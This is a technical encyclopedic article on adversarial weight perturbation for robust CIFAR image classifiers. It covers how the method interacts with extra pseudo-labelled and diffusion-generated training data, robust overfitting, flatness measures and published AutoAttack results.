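# Adversarial weight perturbation combined with extra and generated training data in robust image classifiers

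## Adversarial training, robust overfitting and added training data

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is a technique for training image classifiers to stay accurate when an attacker makes small, deliberate changes to an image. It is a variant of adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked images; AWP also perturbs the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced AWP to address a weakness of adversarially trained networks, which resist attacks far better on their training images than on new ones. Other groups addressed the same weakness by training on more images, at first real pictures from outside the benchmark and later artificial ones from generative models. Each method works on its own, but because both address the same weakness, a network trained with one may gain little from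 the other.

### Adversarial examples

Most experiments on the subject use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but the classifier gets it wrong. Croce and Hein (2020) define the term formally in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. If a classifier correctly assigns an image x to class c, then an image z is an adversarial example when the classifier's highest-scoring class for z is not c, z lies within a distance ε of x, and z is a valid image.

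The usual distance is the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single value in the image. A pixel stores its red, green and blue brightness as numbers from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 allows all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image to change at once, each by at most 8 levels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) describes this limit as standard for CIFAR-10, and the figures below use it unless otherwise stated. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, report that an attack within this limit reduced a normally trained network's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images from 96.0% to 0.0%.

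### Adversarial training

The standard defence comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote robust training as a minimization wrapped around a maximization. For n training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, a network $f_w$ with weights w, and a loss ℓ that is large when the prediction is wrong, the problem is

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i'),\,y_i\big).$$

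The inner maximization attacks the network by searching for the permitted version of each image on which the loss is highest. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to make the loss low on these attacked versions. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program computes the attacked versions and then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights, using them in place of the original images.

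Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the program approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the limit, moves every pixel value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss, clips the result back to within ε of the original image, and repeats:

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(x' + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x'}\ell(f_w(x'),y)\big).$$

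Here $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the clipping, and "PGD-10" means ten such steps. The evidence that PGD approximates the true maximum well is experimental. Mądry's group restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes about ten times as much computing time as ordinary training. In Hendrycks's comparison, adversarial training raised the network's accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 45.8% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 96.0% to 87.3%.

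That loss of ordinary accuracy is what TRADES tries to manage. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts: images that the classifier gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change carries them across. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

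$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_w(x),y\big)\;+\;\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_w(x)\,\|\,f_w(x')\big).$$

The cross-entropy term CE rewards the correct label on the unaltered image. The Kullback–Leibler term KL measures how far the predicted class probabilities shift between the unaltered and the attacked image, so minimizing it makes predictions more stable. The weight β sets how much KL counts relative to CE. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on a small network, accuracy under a PGD attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. The KL term doesn't use labels, so TRADES is well suited to unlabelled images.

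### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and a weak attack can overstate it by missing adversarial examples that a stronger attack would find.

PGD can be weak in just this way. Croce and Hein traced the failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when a network is extremely confident. On one published CIFAR-10 defence the gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, was enough to make the attack work again. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

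- a version of PGD that shortens its own steps when progress stalls, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network, up to 5,000 times.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in AutoAttack. Across more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten points. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, and it is now the common standard. "Robust accuracy" below means accuracy under AutoAttack except where a sentence names PGD, because results from the two are not directly comparable. TRADES scored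 56.6% against 20-step PGD in its own paper, but *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* lists it at 53.1% under AutoAttack. That 3.5-point difference is as large as many of the improvements discussed here.

### The generalization gap and robust overfitting

The experiment that motivated AWP, reported in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, adversarially trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). It used PGD-10 attacks for both training and testing. At the end, the network withstood PGD-10 on 84% of the training images but only 43% of the test images. This 41-point difference is the robust generalization gap. In ordinary training, the corresponding gap on unaltered images stays below 10 points.

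This run also showed robust overfitting. Robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, just after a scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then fell for the rest of the run while robust training accuracy kept rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the phenomenon in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and found it on every dataset they tried. Their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD was 56.8% at its best checkpoint and 48.6% at the end of training. Accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255. Ordinary networks rarely overfit this way, and practitioners usually train them for as long as they can.

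Early stopping is the simplest remedy for robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to choose when to stop, and recovered nearly all of the best checkpoint's accuracy. Plain adversarial training with early stopping matched the published result of TRADES, which suggests that much of the apparent progress of those years came from picking a good checkpoint. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights and two kinds of image augmentation. None of these beat early stopping, but adding unlabelled images did, raising the accuracy of a PreAct ResNet-18's best checkpoint under PGD from 53.3% to 59.8%.

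However, a method that narrows the gap is useful only if robust test accuracy rises. Stopping near epoch 100 leaves robust accuracy on the training images at about 60%, so the gap is narrow partly because the network has not yet learned its training set very well.

### Three ways of using more images

Theoretical work gives a reason to expect that robustness needs more data. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) studies a toy problem in which each of two classes is a Gaussian cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. If $n_0$ labelled examples are enough for passable clean accuracy, then passable robust accuracy takes roughly $n_0\cdot\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ examples, which is far more when $d$ is large. An earlier theorem by Schmidt and others shows that, up to a logarithmic factor, no learning method can do with fewer. Carmon and colleagues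 added a proof that only $n_0$ of the examples need labels if unlabelled ones are plentiful. Photographs do not follow this Gaussian model, but the result gave researchers a reason to look for unlabelled images.

**Pre-training on another dataset.** Hendrycks and colleagues first trained a network adversarially on ImageNet, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and then continued for five epochs on CIFAR-10. The first stage used ImageNet's own labels for its 1,000 classes, so the images didn't need CIFAR-10 labels. Pre-training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.8% to 57.4%, though a much heavier attack with 1,000 restarts, run on a tenth of the test set, reduced the pre-trained network's accuracy to 52.9%. From here on, "added data" means extra images used alongside the original ones in the same training run, which excludes pre-training.

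**Pseudo-labelling real images.** Robust self-training (RST), the method of Carmon and colleagues, takes its extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset. Most of that collection shows things outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these", took the 50,000 best-scoring images for each real class, and excluded anything close to a CIFAR-10 test image. A second network, trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary non-robust way, then assigned labels, known as pseudo-labels, to the 500,000 images. They used the TRADES loss to train a robust network on the original and extra images together. Its accuracy under their strongest PGD attack was 62.5%, seven points above TRADES alone.

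Pseudo-labels work almost as well as true labels. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers whose extra images do have true labels, adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised PGD accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% (at a limit of 4/255), and adding them with true labels raised it to 86.4%. The choice of images matters more. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a gain of 0.71 points from selecting a new set of 500,000 images with a different classifier, and 1.83 points from increasing the number of images from 200,000 to 500,000. Two papers that both add "500K images" may therefore have added somewhat different data. Another practical problem is that 80 Million Tiny Images is no longer available, because it was found to contain offensive pictures.

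A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) generated a million images with DDPM, a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. DDPM produces images without labels, so an ordinary classifier again supplies pseudo-labels. The classifier that Gowal and colleagues used was right on 95.7% of the CIFAR-10 test set. Each training batch contains three original images for every seven generated ones. In Rebuffi and colleagues' tests, which add a further attack to AutoAttack, robust accuracy rose from 54.4% to 60.7%.

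A model trained on 50,000 images can generate pictures that help a classifier learn more than it could from those images alone, seemingly because the new pictures fill in the space between the originals. Rebuffi's group matched each new picture to its nearest neighbour in a space of visual features. For DDPM images, the neighbour was a test image in 20% of cases, a training image in 22%, and another DDPM image in the rest. Conventional augmentation, which crops, masks or blends existing pictures, stays closer to the originals. With the blending method MixUp, 96% of the neighbours were training images. Two older types of generator, whose samples resembled one another more, gave gains of only 1.1 and 1.6 points.

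Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced DDPM with a newer model, EDM, whose images match the statistics of real ones more closely. Their version of EDM generates images of a requested class, which then serves as the label. They generated up to 50 million images. An epoch still consists of 50,000 images however large the pool, so it needs no more compute. The same architecture that Rebuffi's group had brought to 60.7% now reached 67.2%, and a larger one reached 70.7%. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still treats this recipe as the state of the art and builds on it.

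### Network names and weight averaging

Most of these comparisons use WideResNets, whose names give their dimensions. WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and 36 million weights, and is ten times as wide as the basic design. WRN-70-16 is the larger network that reached 70.7%. Without added data, Rebuffi and colleagues measured 54.4% for WRN-28-10 and 57.2% for WRN-70-16. Because size alone adds a few points, results from networks of different sizes are poor evidence about a training method.

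Most of the stronger recipes also use weight averaging. Alongside the weights w, the training program keeps a running average $\bar w$, which it updates after every step by

$$\bar w \leftarrow \tau\,\bar w + (1-\tau)\,w,$$

and it is $\bar w$ that goes to the test. With τ = 0.995, the value that Rebuffi's group used with added data, the average reaches back over roughly the last 200 steps; their value without added data, 0.999, gives about 1,000. The averaged network is usually more robust than the final one. Since averaging and AWP may do part of the same work, a test of AWP needs to state whether averaging was on.

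### The comparison that answers the question

AWP adds one step to adversarial training. Before each update, it moves the weights a small, bounded distance in the direction that most raises the adversarial loss, then uses the gradient computed there for the update. Testing whether this still helps when a network has added data requires comparing the robust accuracies of four training runs.

| | Original images only | With added data |
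|---|---|---|
| **AWP off** | A | B |
| **AWP on** | C | D |

The AWP gain is the difference down a column: C − A on the original images, D − B with added data. The interaction is the difference between those gains,

$$\text{interaction} = (D-B)-(C-A).$$

If the interaction is zero, the benefits of AWP and of the added data add up in full. If it is negative, they overlap. AWP can still be useful when they overlap. For example, if AWP added three points on the original images and one point with added data, the interaction would be −2, but a developer would still want the one point. Whether to use AWP therefore depends on D − B, not on the interaction.

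The choice of checkpoint can change the measured interaction between AWP and added data. In the CIFAR-10 run by Rice and colleagues, cell A would be 56.8% at the best checkpoint and 48.6% at the last one. If AWP prevents the late decline, a comparison of last checkpoints attributes to AWP up to eight points that early stopping alone would have recovered. Added data also prevent the decline, so D − B would not include those points and the interaction would appear strongly negative. Training length can also affect the comparison. Rebuffi's group trained for 400 epochs without added data and 800 with it, so comparisons within either column are fair, but comparisons between columns mix the effect of added data with that of longer training.

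Chance variation between training runs also limits what can be concluded. Ten WRN-28-10 networks that Rebuffi and colleagues trained without added data varied by ±0.39 points, and five that Wang and colleagues trained with a million generated images varied by ±0.12. If these figures are standard deviations and AWP doesn't change them, an AWP gain measured from single runs would have an uncertainty of about 0.55 points without added data and 0.17 with it. The uncertainty in the interaction, which is the difference between those two gains, would be nearly 0.6 points, so an interaction of half a point measured with one run per condition could easily be noise.

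## How weight perturbation works in a training step with mixed data

In the four-run comparison above, the runs with AWP perform one more operation on each batch than the runs without it. This operation treats original and added images alike, so the make-up of the batch affects which way the weights move.

### The objective and the limit on the weights

Ordinary adversarial training minimizes ρ(w), the average loss on attacked images. Wu, Xia and Wang, who introduced AWP in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, also wanted the loss to stay low when the weights change slightly, because they had found that networks with this property have a smaller robust generalization gap. So they added the rise in loss that a weight change v produces:

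$$\rho(w)+\big(\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)\big)=\rho(w+v).$$

The sum is just the loss at the changed weights. Taking the worst v from a permitted set $\mathcal V$ gives the AWP objective:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{v\in\mathcal V}\ \rho(w+v).$$

Inside ρ, each image still gets its own attack, but all images share a single v. The worst v is the one that raises the average loss the most, though it may well lower the loss on some images.

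The permitted set limits each layer separately. If $w_l$ is the weights of layer l and $v_l$ is their change, then

$$\|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\|,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squares. For a layer of norm 10 and γ = 0.005, the change can have a norm of at most 0.05, spread over all the weights in the layer.

The limit is relative for two reasons. First, typical weight sizes differ from layer to layer, so a fixed limit that suited one layer would be too loose or too tight for another. Second, many networks use the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output the same. Under a fixed limit, however, the first layer's weights could then change only a tenth as much relative to their size, and the next layer's ten times as much.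 A relative limit avoids this because it scales with the weights.

### One training step

With the default settings, the program does four things for each batch of m images:

1. It attacks the images, running ten PGD steps against the current network from a random start.
2. It computes the gradient of the batch's adversarial loss with respect to the weights, and moves each layer uphill by a small distance.
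3. It computes a second gradient at these perturbed weights, on the same attacked images.
4. It uses the second gradient to update the weights, and takes the perturbation away again.

The uphill move in the second item is

$$v_l\leftarrow\Pi_\gamma\!\left(v_l+\eta_2\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}\right),\qquad g_l=\nabla_{v_l}\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i\big).$$

Here v starts at zero, $\eta_2$ is a step size, and $\Pi_\gamma$ shortens $v_l$ to length $\gamma\|w_l\|$ if it is longer than that. The update, with learning rate $\eta_3$, is

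$$w\leftarrow(w+v)-\eta_3\,\nabla_{w+v}\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i\big)-v.$$

The two v's outside the gradient cancel, so the update is an ordinary gradient descent step from w, except that the gradient is computed at w + v. If the program didn't subtract v, every step would also move the weights in a direction that increases the loss.

By default, $\eta_2$ equals γ and there is one uphill step, which simplifies the formula to $v_l=\gamma\|w_l\|\,g_l/\|g_l\|$. Each layer moves by exactly its limit, so the projection changes nothing. The size of the gradient does not matter either, and the layer of norm 10 moves by 0.05 whether its gradient is large or tiny. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant therefore does not change v, but giving added images more weight relative to original ones does.

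The direction of the weight perturbation matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues compared AWP with random weight changes of the same relative size. Random changes had to be as large as the weights (γ = 1) to make the loss about as flat as AWP made it with γ = 0.005. Random changes hardly improved robust accuracy at any size, and they reduced it from γ = 0.6 upwards.

### Original and added images in the same batch

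Robust self-training (RST), the method that adds 500,000 pseudo-labelled images, trains with the TRADES loss. When AWP is on, the program first attacks each image by maximizing the KL term. It then computes the weight perturbation from the complete TRADES loss, so v pushes against accuracy on the unaltered images as well as against stability under attack. In the RST version, both terms cover both kinds of image:

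$$L(w+v)=L_{\text{orig}}(w+v)+\lambda\,L_{\text{added}}(w+v),$$

where each L is the average TRADES loss over one kind of image, with pseudo-labels for the added ones. Four quantities therefore enter v: a cross-entropy term and a KL term for the original images, and the same pair for the added ones. A wrong pseudo-label affects v through the cross-entropy term alone.

Carmon and colleagues give the original and unlabelled images equal total weight in the loss. Each unlabelled image has a weight of only 0.1, but their formula sums over images, and there are ten times as many unlabelled ones. They implement this weighting by filling each batch with 128 original and 128 pseudo-labelled images and averaging the loss over the batch. This corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above, which uses averages. Wu's group kept the baselines' original settings for their RST experiment, which implies the same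 even split.

Later recipes use a larger share of added images. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reports that a ratio of three original images to seven pseudo-labelled ones worked best, with robust accuracy 0.95 points higher than at an even split. As the share of original images rose beyond half, robustness gradually fell to the level of training without added data. A 0.95-point difference could hide a gain from AWP or be mistaken for one, so a fair test needs the same ratio with and without AWP.

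Wang and colleagues use 30% original images with a pool of one million generated images. In a batch of 512, that makes about 154 original images and 358 generated ones. The gradient that sets v is then

$$g=0.3\,g_{\text{orig}}+0.7\,g_{\text{gen}},$$

where $g_{\text{orig}}$ and $g_{\text{gen}}$ are the average gradients of the two groups. If these point the same way, the ratio has no effect on v. Suppose instead that they are equally long and at right angles in every layer. Over a distance this short the loss is close to linear, so v would raise the loss on generated images 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as much as the loss on original ones. For pools above one million, Wang's group lower the original share to 20%, or about 102 images in 512, and the factor becomes four. Real gradients probably lie somewhere between these two cases, since both groups show the same ten classes.

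The two gradients are unlikely to be equal in length either, because the network trains on each original image far more often than on each generated one. An epoch in Wang's recipe has 15,000 original and 35,000 generated images, so over 400 epochs the network trains on each original image about 120 times and on each of the million generated images about 14 times. An image that the network has learned well has a low loss and usually a small gradient, so this difference would shift v further towards the generated images. But the generated images may be easy to learn, because Wang's group generated five million and kept the 20% that an ordinary classifier scored highest in each class.

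A program can compute v from only part of the batch. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) train on a lightly altered copy of each image along with heavily altered copies. To save time, they compute v from the lightly altered copies alone, then use it when computing the loss on all the copies. A program could similarly compute v from only the 154 original images in Wang's batch, which would direct the perturbation at the images that the network trains on most often and is most likely to memorize.

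### Perturbation size, number of steps and cost

Wu's group tested AWP's settings on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct ResNet-18 and no added data, measuring accuracy under 20-step PGD. AWP clearly improved both plain adversarial training and TRADES for γ between 0.001 and 0.005, although the best value differed between the two methods. In a second experiment, on plain adversarial training only, the useful range extended to 0.01. At γ = 0.02, the network had the flattest loss and the smallest robust generalization gap, but its robust accuracy fell on both training and test images because the perturbation had made the training set too hard to learn. In their main experiments, Wu's group used 0.01 for the small network and 0.005 for WideResNets.

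Robust accuracy was nearly the same whether the search for the worst v took one, five or ten uphill steps. A single cycle of attacking the images and then computing v gave 55.39%, and repeating the cycle two or three times, with the images attacked again on the perturbed network, added little. This was so even though the attacked images are slightly out of date in a single cycle. PGD finds them for the network at w, but the training gradient comes from the network at w + v.

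AWP adds one pass to each training step, where a pass is one run forwards and one run backwards through the network. Ordinary adversarial training already takes eleven passes, ten for PGD-10 and one for the weight update. The extra pass computes the gradient that sets v and adds 1/11 ≈ 9% more work. Wu's group measured about 8% more training time. Repeating the attack and weight perturbation once would bring the total to 23 passes, roughly double the number in ordinary adversarial training.

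Added data don't change this percentage, because the program does the same work on every image. Carmon's group trained their RST network for 28 hours on four GPUs, so AWP would have added a little over two hours. A shorter attack raises the percentage. Addepalli's group use two attack steps, so a batch takes three passes, and a full AWP step would add a third. Computing v from only one of the three copies of each image reduces the extra work to about 11%.

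### Letting only some examples drive the perturbation

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, tested which examples AWP needs to perturb the weights against. They sorted the attacked training images by loss and let only some contribute to v. Perturbing against low-loss images was enough to stop robust overfitting. When they perturbed only against high-loss images, robust overfitting continued and robust accuracy fell. They argue that robust overfitting comes from memorizing easy examples, and that making the network withstand weight changes on hard examples uses up capacity it needs for resisting attacks.

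Their method, Robust Weight Perturbation (RWP), puts a threshold $c_{\min}$ on the loss:

$$g=\nabla_v\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb 1\big[\ell(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i)\le c_{\min}\big]\;\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i\big).$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 for an image at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. RWP takes up to ten ascent steps per batch. After each step, it rescales v to the maximum length γ allows and rechecks the losses. It stops once no image is below the threshold. Setting the threshold $c_{\min}$ to 0 gives ordinary adversarial training, and setting it to infinity gives AWP.

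For CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues found that $c_{\min}=1.7$ worked best. A cross-entropy loss of 1.7 means the network gives the correct class a probability of $e^{-1.7}$, or 18%. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so an image qualifies if the network does noticeably better on it than guessing. Few images qualify early in training, so RWP rarely perturbs the weights at first and does so more often as the network learns. The threshold controls when and in which direction the weights move, but RWP moves them the full distance even if only one image in the batch qualifies.

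The number of steps matters more for RWP than for AWP. Robust accuracy rose with more steps up to about seven, then levelled off. If images remain below the threshold throughout, RWP's ten extra passes on top of eleven add about 90% to the training time, compared with 9% for AWP.

Yu's group applied both methods to RST, which used 500,000 extra images, and to plain adversarial training and TRADES, which used only the original images. The AutoAttack figures below come from *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, and all the networks are WideResNets.

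| Training method | Added data | PGD-20, AWP | PGD-20, RWP | AutoAttack, AWP | AutoAttack, RWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | No | 58.57% | 62.87% | 53.63% | 54.61% |
| TRADES | No | 59.20% | 60.45% | 55.32% | 57.20% |
| RST | Yes | 63.67% | 64.11% | 59.80% | 60.36% |

RWP beats AWP in every row, but the margin depends heavily on the attack. With plain adversarial training, RWP leads by 4.3 points under PGD but by only 1.0 under AutoAttack, so most of the PGD lead comes from images that AutoAttack breaks and PGD does not. With added data, the lead under AutoAttack is 0.56 points, which is small but well above the reported variation of less than 0.1.

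The same experiments allow a rough estimate of the interaction for RWP, because RST is TRADES with added data. Compared with no weight perturbation, RWP raised robust accuracy from 52.64% to 57.20% (4.56 points) on the original images, but only from 59.71% to 60.36% (0.65 points) with the added images. The interaction is therefore about −3.9 points, so most of the benefit of RWP overlaps with that of the added data. The estimate is rough because the TRADES networks were WRN-34-10 and the RST networks were WRN-28-10, but the interaction is far too large for chance variation between runs to explain.

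The choice of threshold may explain part of the overlap. Yu's group chose 1.7 using a small network trained without added data, then used it for all their CIFAR-10 experiments. With added images, different examples fall below the threshold. The network sees the original images more often, which should lower their loss, but RST also selects extra images that are easy to classify. It is therefore hard to predict which set of images will have more influence on v, and a threshold chosen for RST might have worked better.

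### Whether γ needs retuning for millions of images

The perturbation size has the same problem. Wu's group used γ = 0.005 both for RST and for their WideResNets without added data, and Yu's group followed them. Even without added data, one value doesn't suit every setup. The example commands in the code for *Geometry-aware Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, a later variant of the method, set γ to 0.0125 for plain adversarial training, 0.005 for TRADES and 0.01 for the MART loss. These commands also use different kinds of attack, so the loss function may not be the only reason γ differs.

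A smaller γ is arguably better when data are plentiful. Raising γ narrows the robust generalization gap but makes the training set harder to fit, and the best value balances the two. With millions of images the gap is already smaller, so narrowing it helps less, but a larger γ still makes the training set harder to fit. Wang's group trained a WRN-28-10 with 50 million generated images for 1,600 epochs, and the network saw each generated image about 1.3 times on average and each original image about 320 times. It is very unlikely to have memorized the generated images, but it could have memorized the original ones.

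Batch size pulls the other way. Wu's group trained with 128 images per batch, and Wang's group with 512 to 2,048. To first order, the perturbation raises the loss on a batch by

$$\gamma\sum_l\|w_l\|\,\|g_l\|.$$

The gradient of a small batch includes a good deal of noise from its particular images, which makes $\|g_l\|$ larger. In a batch of 2,048, more of the noise averages out, so the same γ raises the loss by less. A developer who moves to larger batches might therefore need a larger γ to get the same effect.

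Because these two arguments conflict, the practical answer is to retune γ. A reasonable search would include zero, values below 0.001 (the low end of the published range), 0.005 and 0.01. It should use held-out images, because picking the best of several values on the test set would produce a small apparent gain. Until someone does this, a comparison at γ = 0.005 measures the AWP gain only at that setting. A gain near zero with added data could mean that AWP no longer helps, or that 0.005 is the wrong size for the new training set.

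## Theory and training curves on whether the two gains should overlap

Whether the gains from AWP and added data overlap depends on how much of the robust generalization gap is left for AWP to close, and on what closing it costs. Robust test accuracy equals robust training accuracy minus the gap, which means that

$$\text{AWP gain}=(\text{fall in the gap})-(\text{fall in robust training accuracy}).$$

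Added data leave a smaller gap. If the cost in training accuracy stays the same, the gain can reach zero or turn negative.

### Flatness without weight perturbation

The first evidence of overlap comes from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, the paper that introduced AWP. It plots the weight loss landscape, meaning how the adversarial loss changes as the weights move away from their trained values, for small networks trained on CIFAR-10 by five methods. Wu, Xia and Wang moved the weights along a random direction, scaled to the size of the network's filters, and computed new attacks on the images at each point. Two earlier groups had found no clear link between the landscape and generalization, but they had reused attacks computed for the unmoved network, which underestimates the loss. With new attacks at each point, the smaller a method's generalization gap was,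 the flatter its landscape was.

Plain adversarial training gave the sharpest loss landscape of the five methods. Robust self-training (RST), which adds pseudo-labelled images, gave a flatter one without weight perturbation, as did TRADES, early stopping and the MART loss. RST also uses the TRADES loss, so the plot doesn't show how much of the flattening came from the extra images. The early-stopped network had the flattest landscape but was not the most robust.

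Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured flatness numerically instead of relying on plots. Their average-case measure is the mean rise in adversarial loss over ten random weight changes, each limited to half of each layer's norm. Their worst-case measure is the rise under the most harmful weight change that an attack can find within 0.075% of each layer's norm. Lower values mean a flatter landscape. All the networks below are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, and the accuracies are measured under AutoAttack.

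| Training method | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Same, with early stopping | Average-case | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 89.3% | 37.2% | 45.4% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| With AWP | 56.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| With unlabelled images | 56.8% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| With AutoAugment | 52.1% | 46.0% | 46.5% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
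| With Entropy-SGD | 53.9% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 |

AWP trains against worst-case weight changes, but the network trained with unlabelled images was flatter on both the worst-case and average measures. If AWP works by flattening the loss landscape, then added data have already produced most of the flattening it would provide.

Added data evidently improve a network in some way that flattening alone does not. In the table, Entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to seek flat regions, reached the best average-case flatness but was almost ten points less robust than the network trained with unlabelled images. AutoAugment, a set of learned image alterations, had the best worst-case flatness but was five points less robust than that network. AWP and the unlabelled images both limited robust training accuracy to 57%, but the images gave 5.4 points more robust accuracy on the test set. Stutz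 and colleagues evaluated on 1,000 test images, so each test accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, too small to account for these differences.

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, offer a partial explanation of why more images might flatten the loss landscape. They prove that, under their assumptions, for any small change to the input, some small change to the weights gives the same output. A network that keeps its loss low on altered copies all around an image therefore also keeps it low for a range of nearby weights. But the theorem requires the copies to cover a small ball around each original, and it compares networks that have reached zero loss. A diffusion model's images are mostly new pictures some distance from the originals, and a network adversarially trained on millions of them doesn't get near zero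 loss. The theorem therefore makes overlap between the two gains plausible for image augmentation but has little direct bearing on generated images.

### Sample complexity and the PAC-Bayes bound

A second argument for overlap starts from the cause of the gap. In the toy problem of Schmidt and colleagues (2018), which Carmon and colleagues extended to unlabelled data, a learner tries to separate two clouds of points by averaging the examples it has seen. The average is slightly wrong in every dimension. On an unaltered point, these errors are random in sign and largely cancel. An attacker who can shift every dimension a little chooses the shifts so that the errors add up, and with thousands of dimensions even tiny errors are enough to produce a wrong answer. Averaging over more examples helps because it shrinks every error.

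*Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training* (2025) still gives this need for data as the reason for training on external or generated images. If a shortage of examples is the whole cause of the gap, adding data removes the cause, while AWP only reduces its effect, so AWP would stop helping once there were enough images. The theorem doesn't establish how many that is for photographs, and the number of images may be the wrong measure anyway. According to *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025), training on about 1% of the synthetic images, the ones most similar to the test images, can give robustness comparable to training on the full set. This selection is impractical because it requires the test set, but the result suggests that most of a large pool is redundant.

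Wu, Xia and Wang justify AWP with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of theorem that limits the expected test error of a network whose weights receive random noise u. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, that error is at most

$$\rho(w)+\big(\mathbb E_u[\rho(w+u)]-\rho(w)\big)+4\sqrt{\tfrac1n\left(\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}+\ln\tfrac{2n}{\delta}\right)},$$

where ρ is the error on attacked training images and α is the size of the noise relative to the weights. The second term measures flatness, and AWP minimizes a worst-case version of it. The number of examples n appears explicitly only in the third term, which Wu, Xia and Wang treat as a constant. Going from 50,000 to 550,000 images would cut this term to about a third. It would be wrong to read an AWP gain off the formula, though. The bound is a ceiling, and a lower ceiling does not imply a lower error. It also leaves open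 how ρ and the flatness term change when images are added, which is exactly what decides whether the gains overlap. Finally, it assumes independent draws from the distribution that the test images come from, and images from a generator or a web collection don't satisfy that.

### Robust overfitting with added images

Training curves give more direct evidence. Rebuffi and colleagues tracked the robust test accuracy of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 under a 40-step PGD attack. Without added data, accuracy began to fall shortly after the learning rate dropped two-thirds of the way through training. When they added 500,000 pseudo-labelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, it did not fall.

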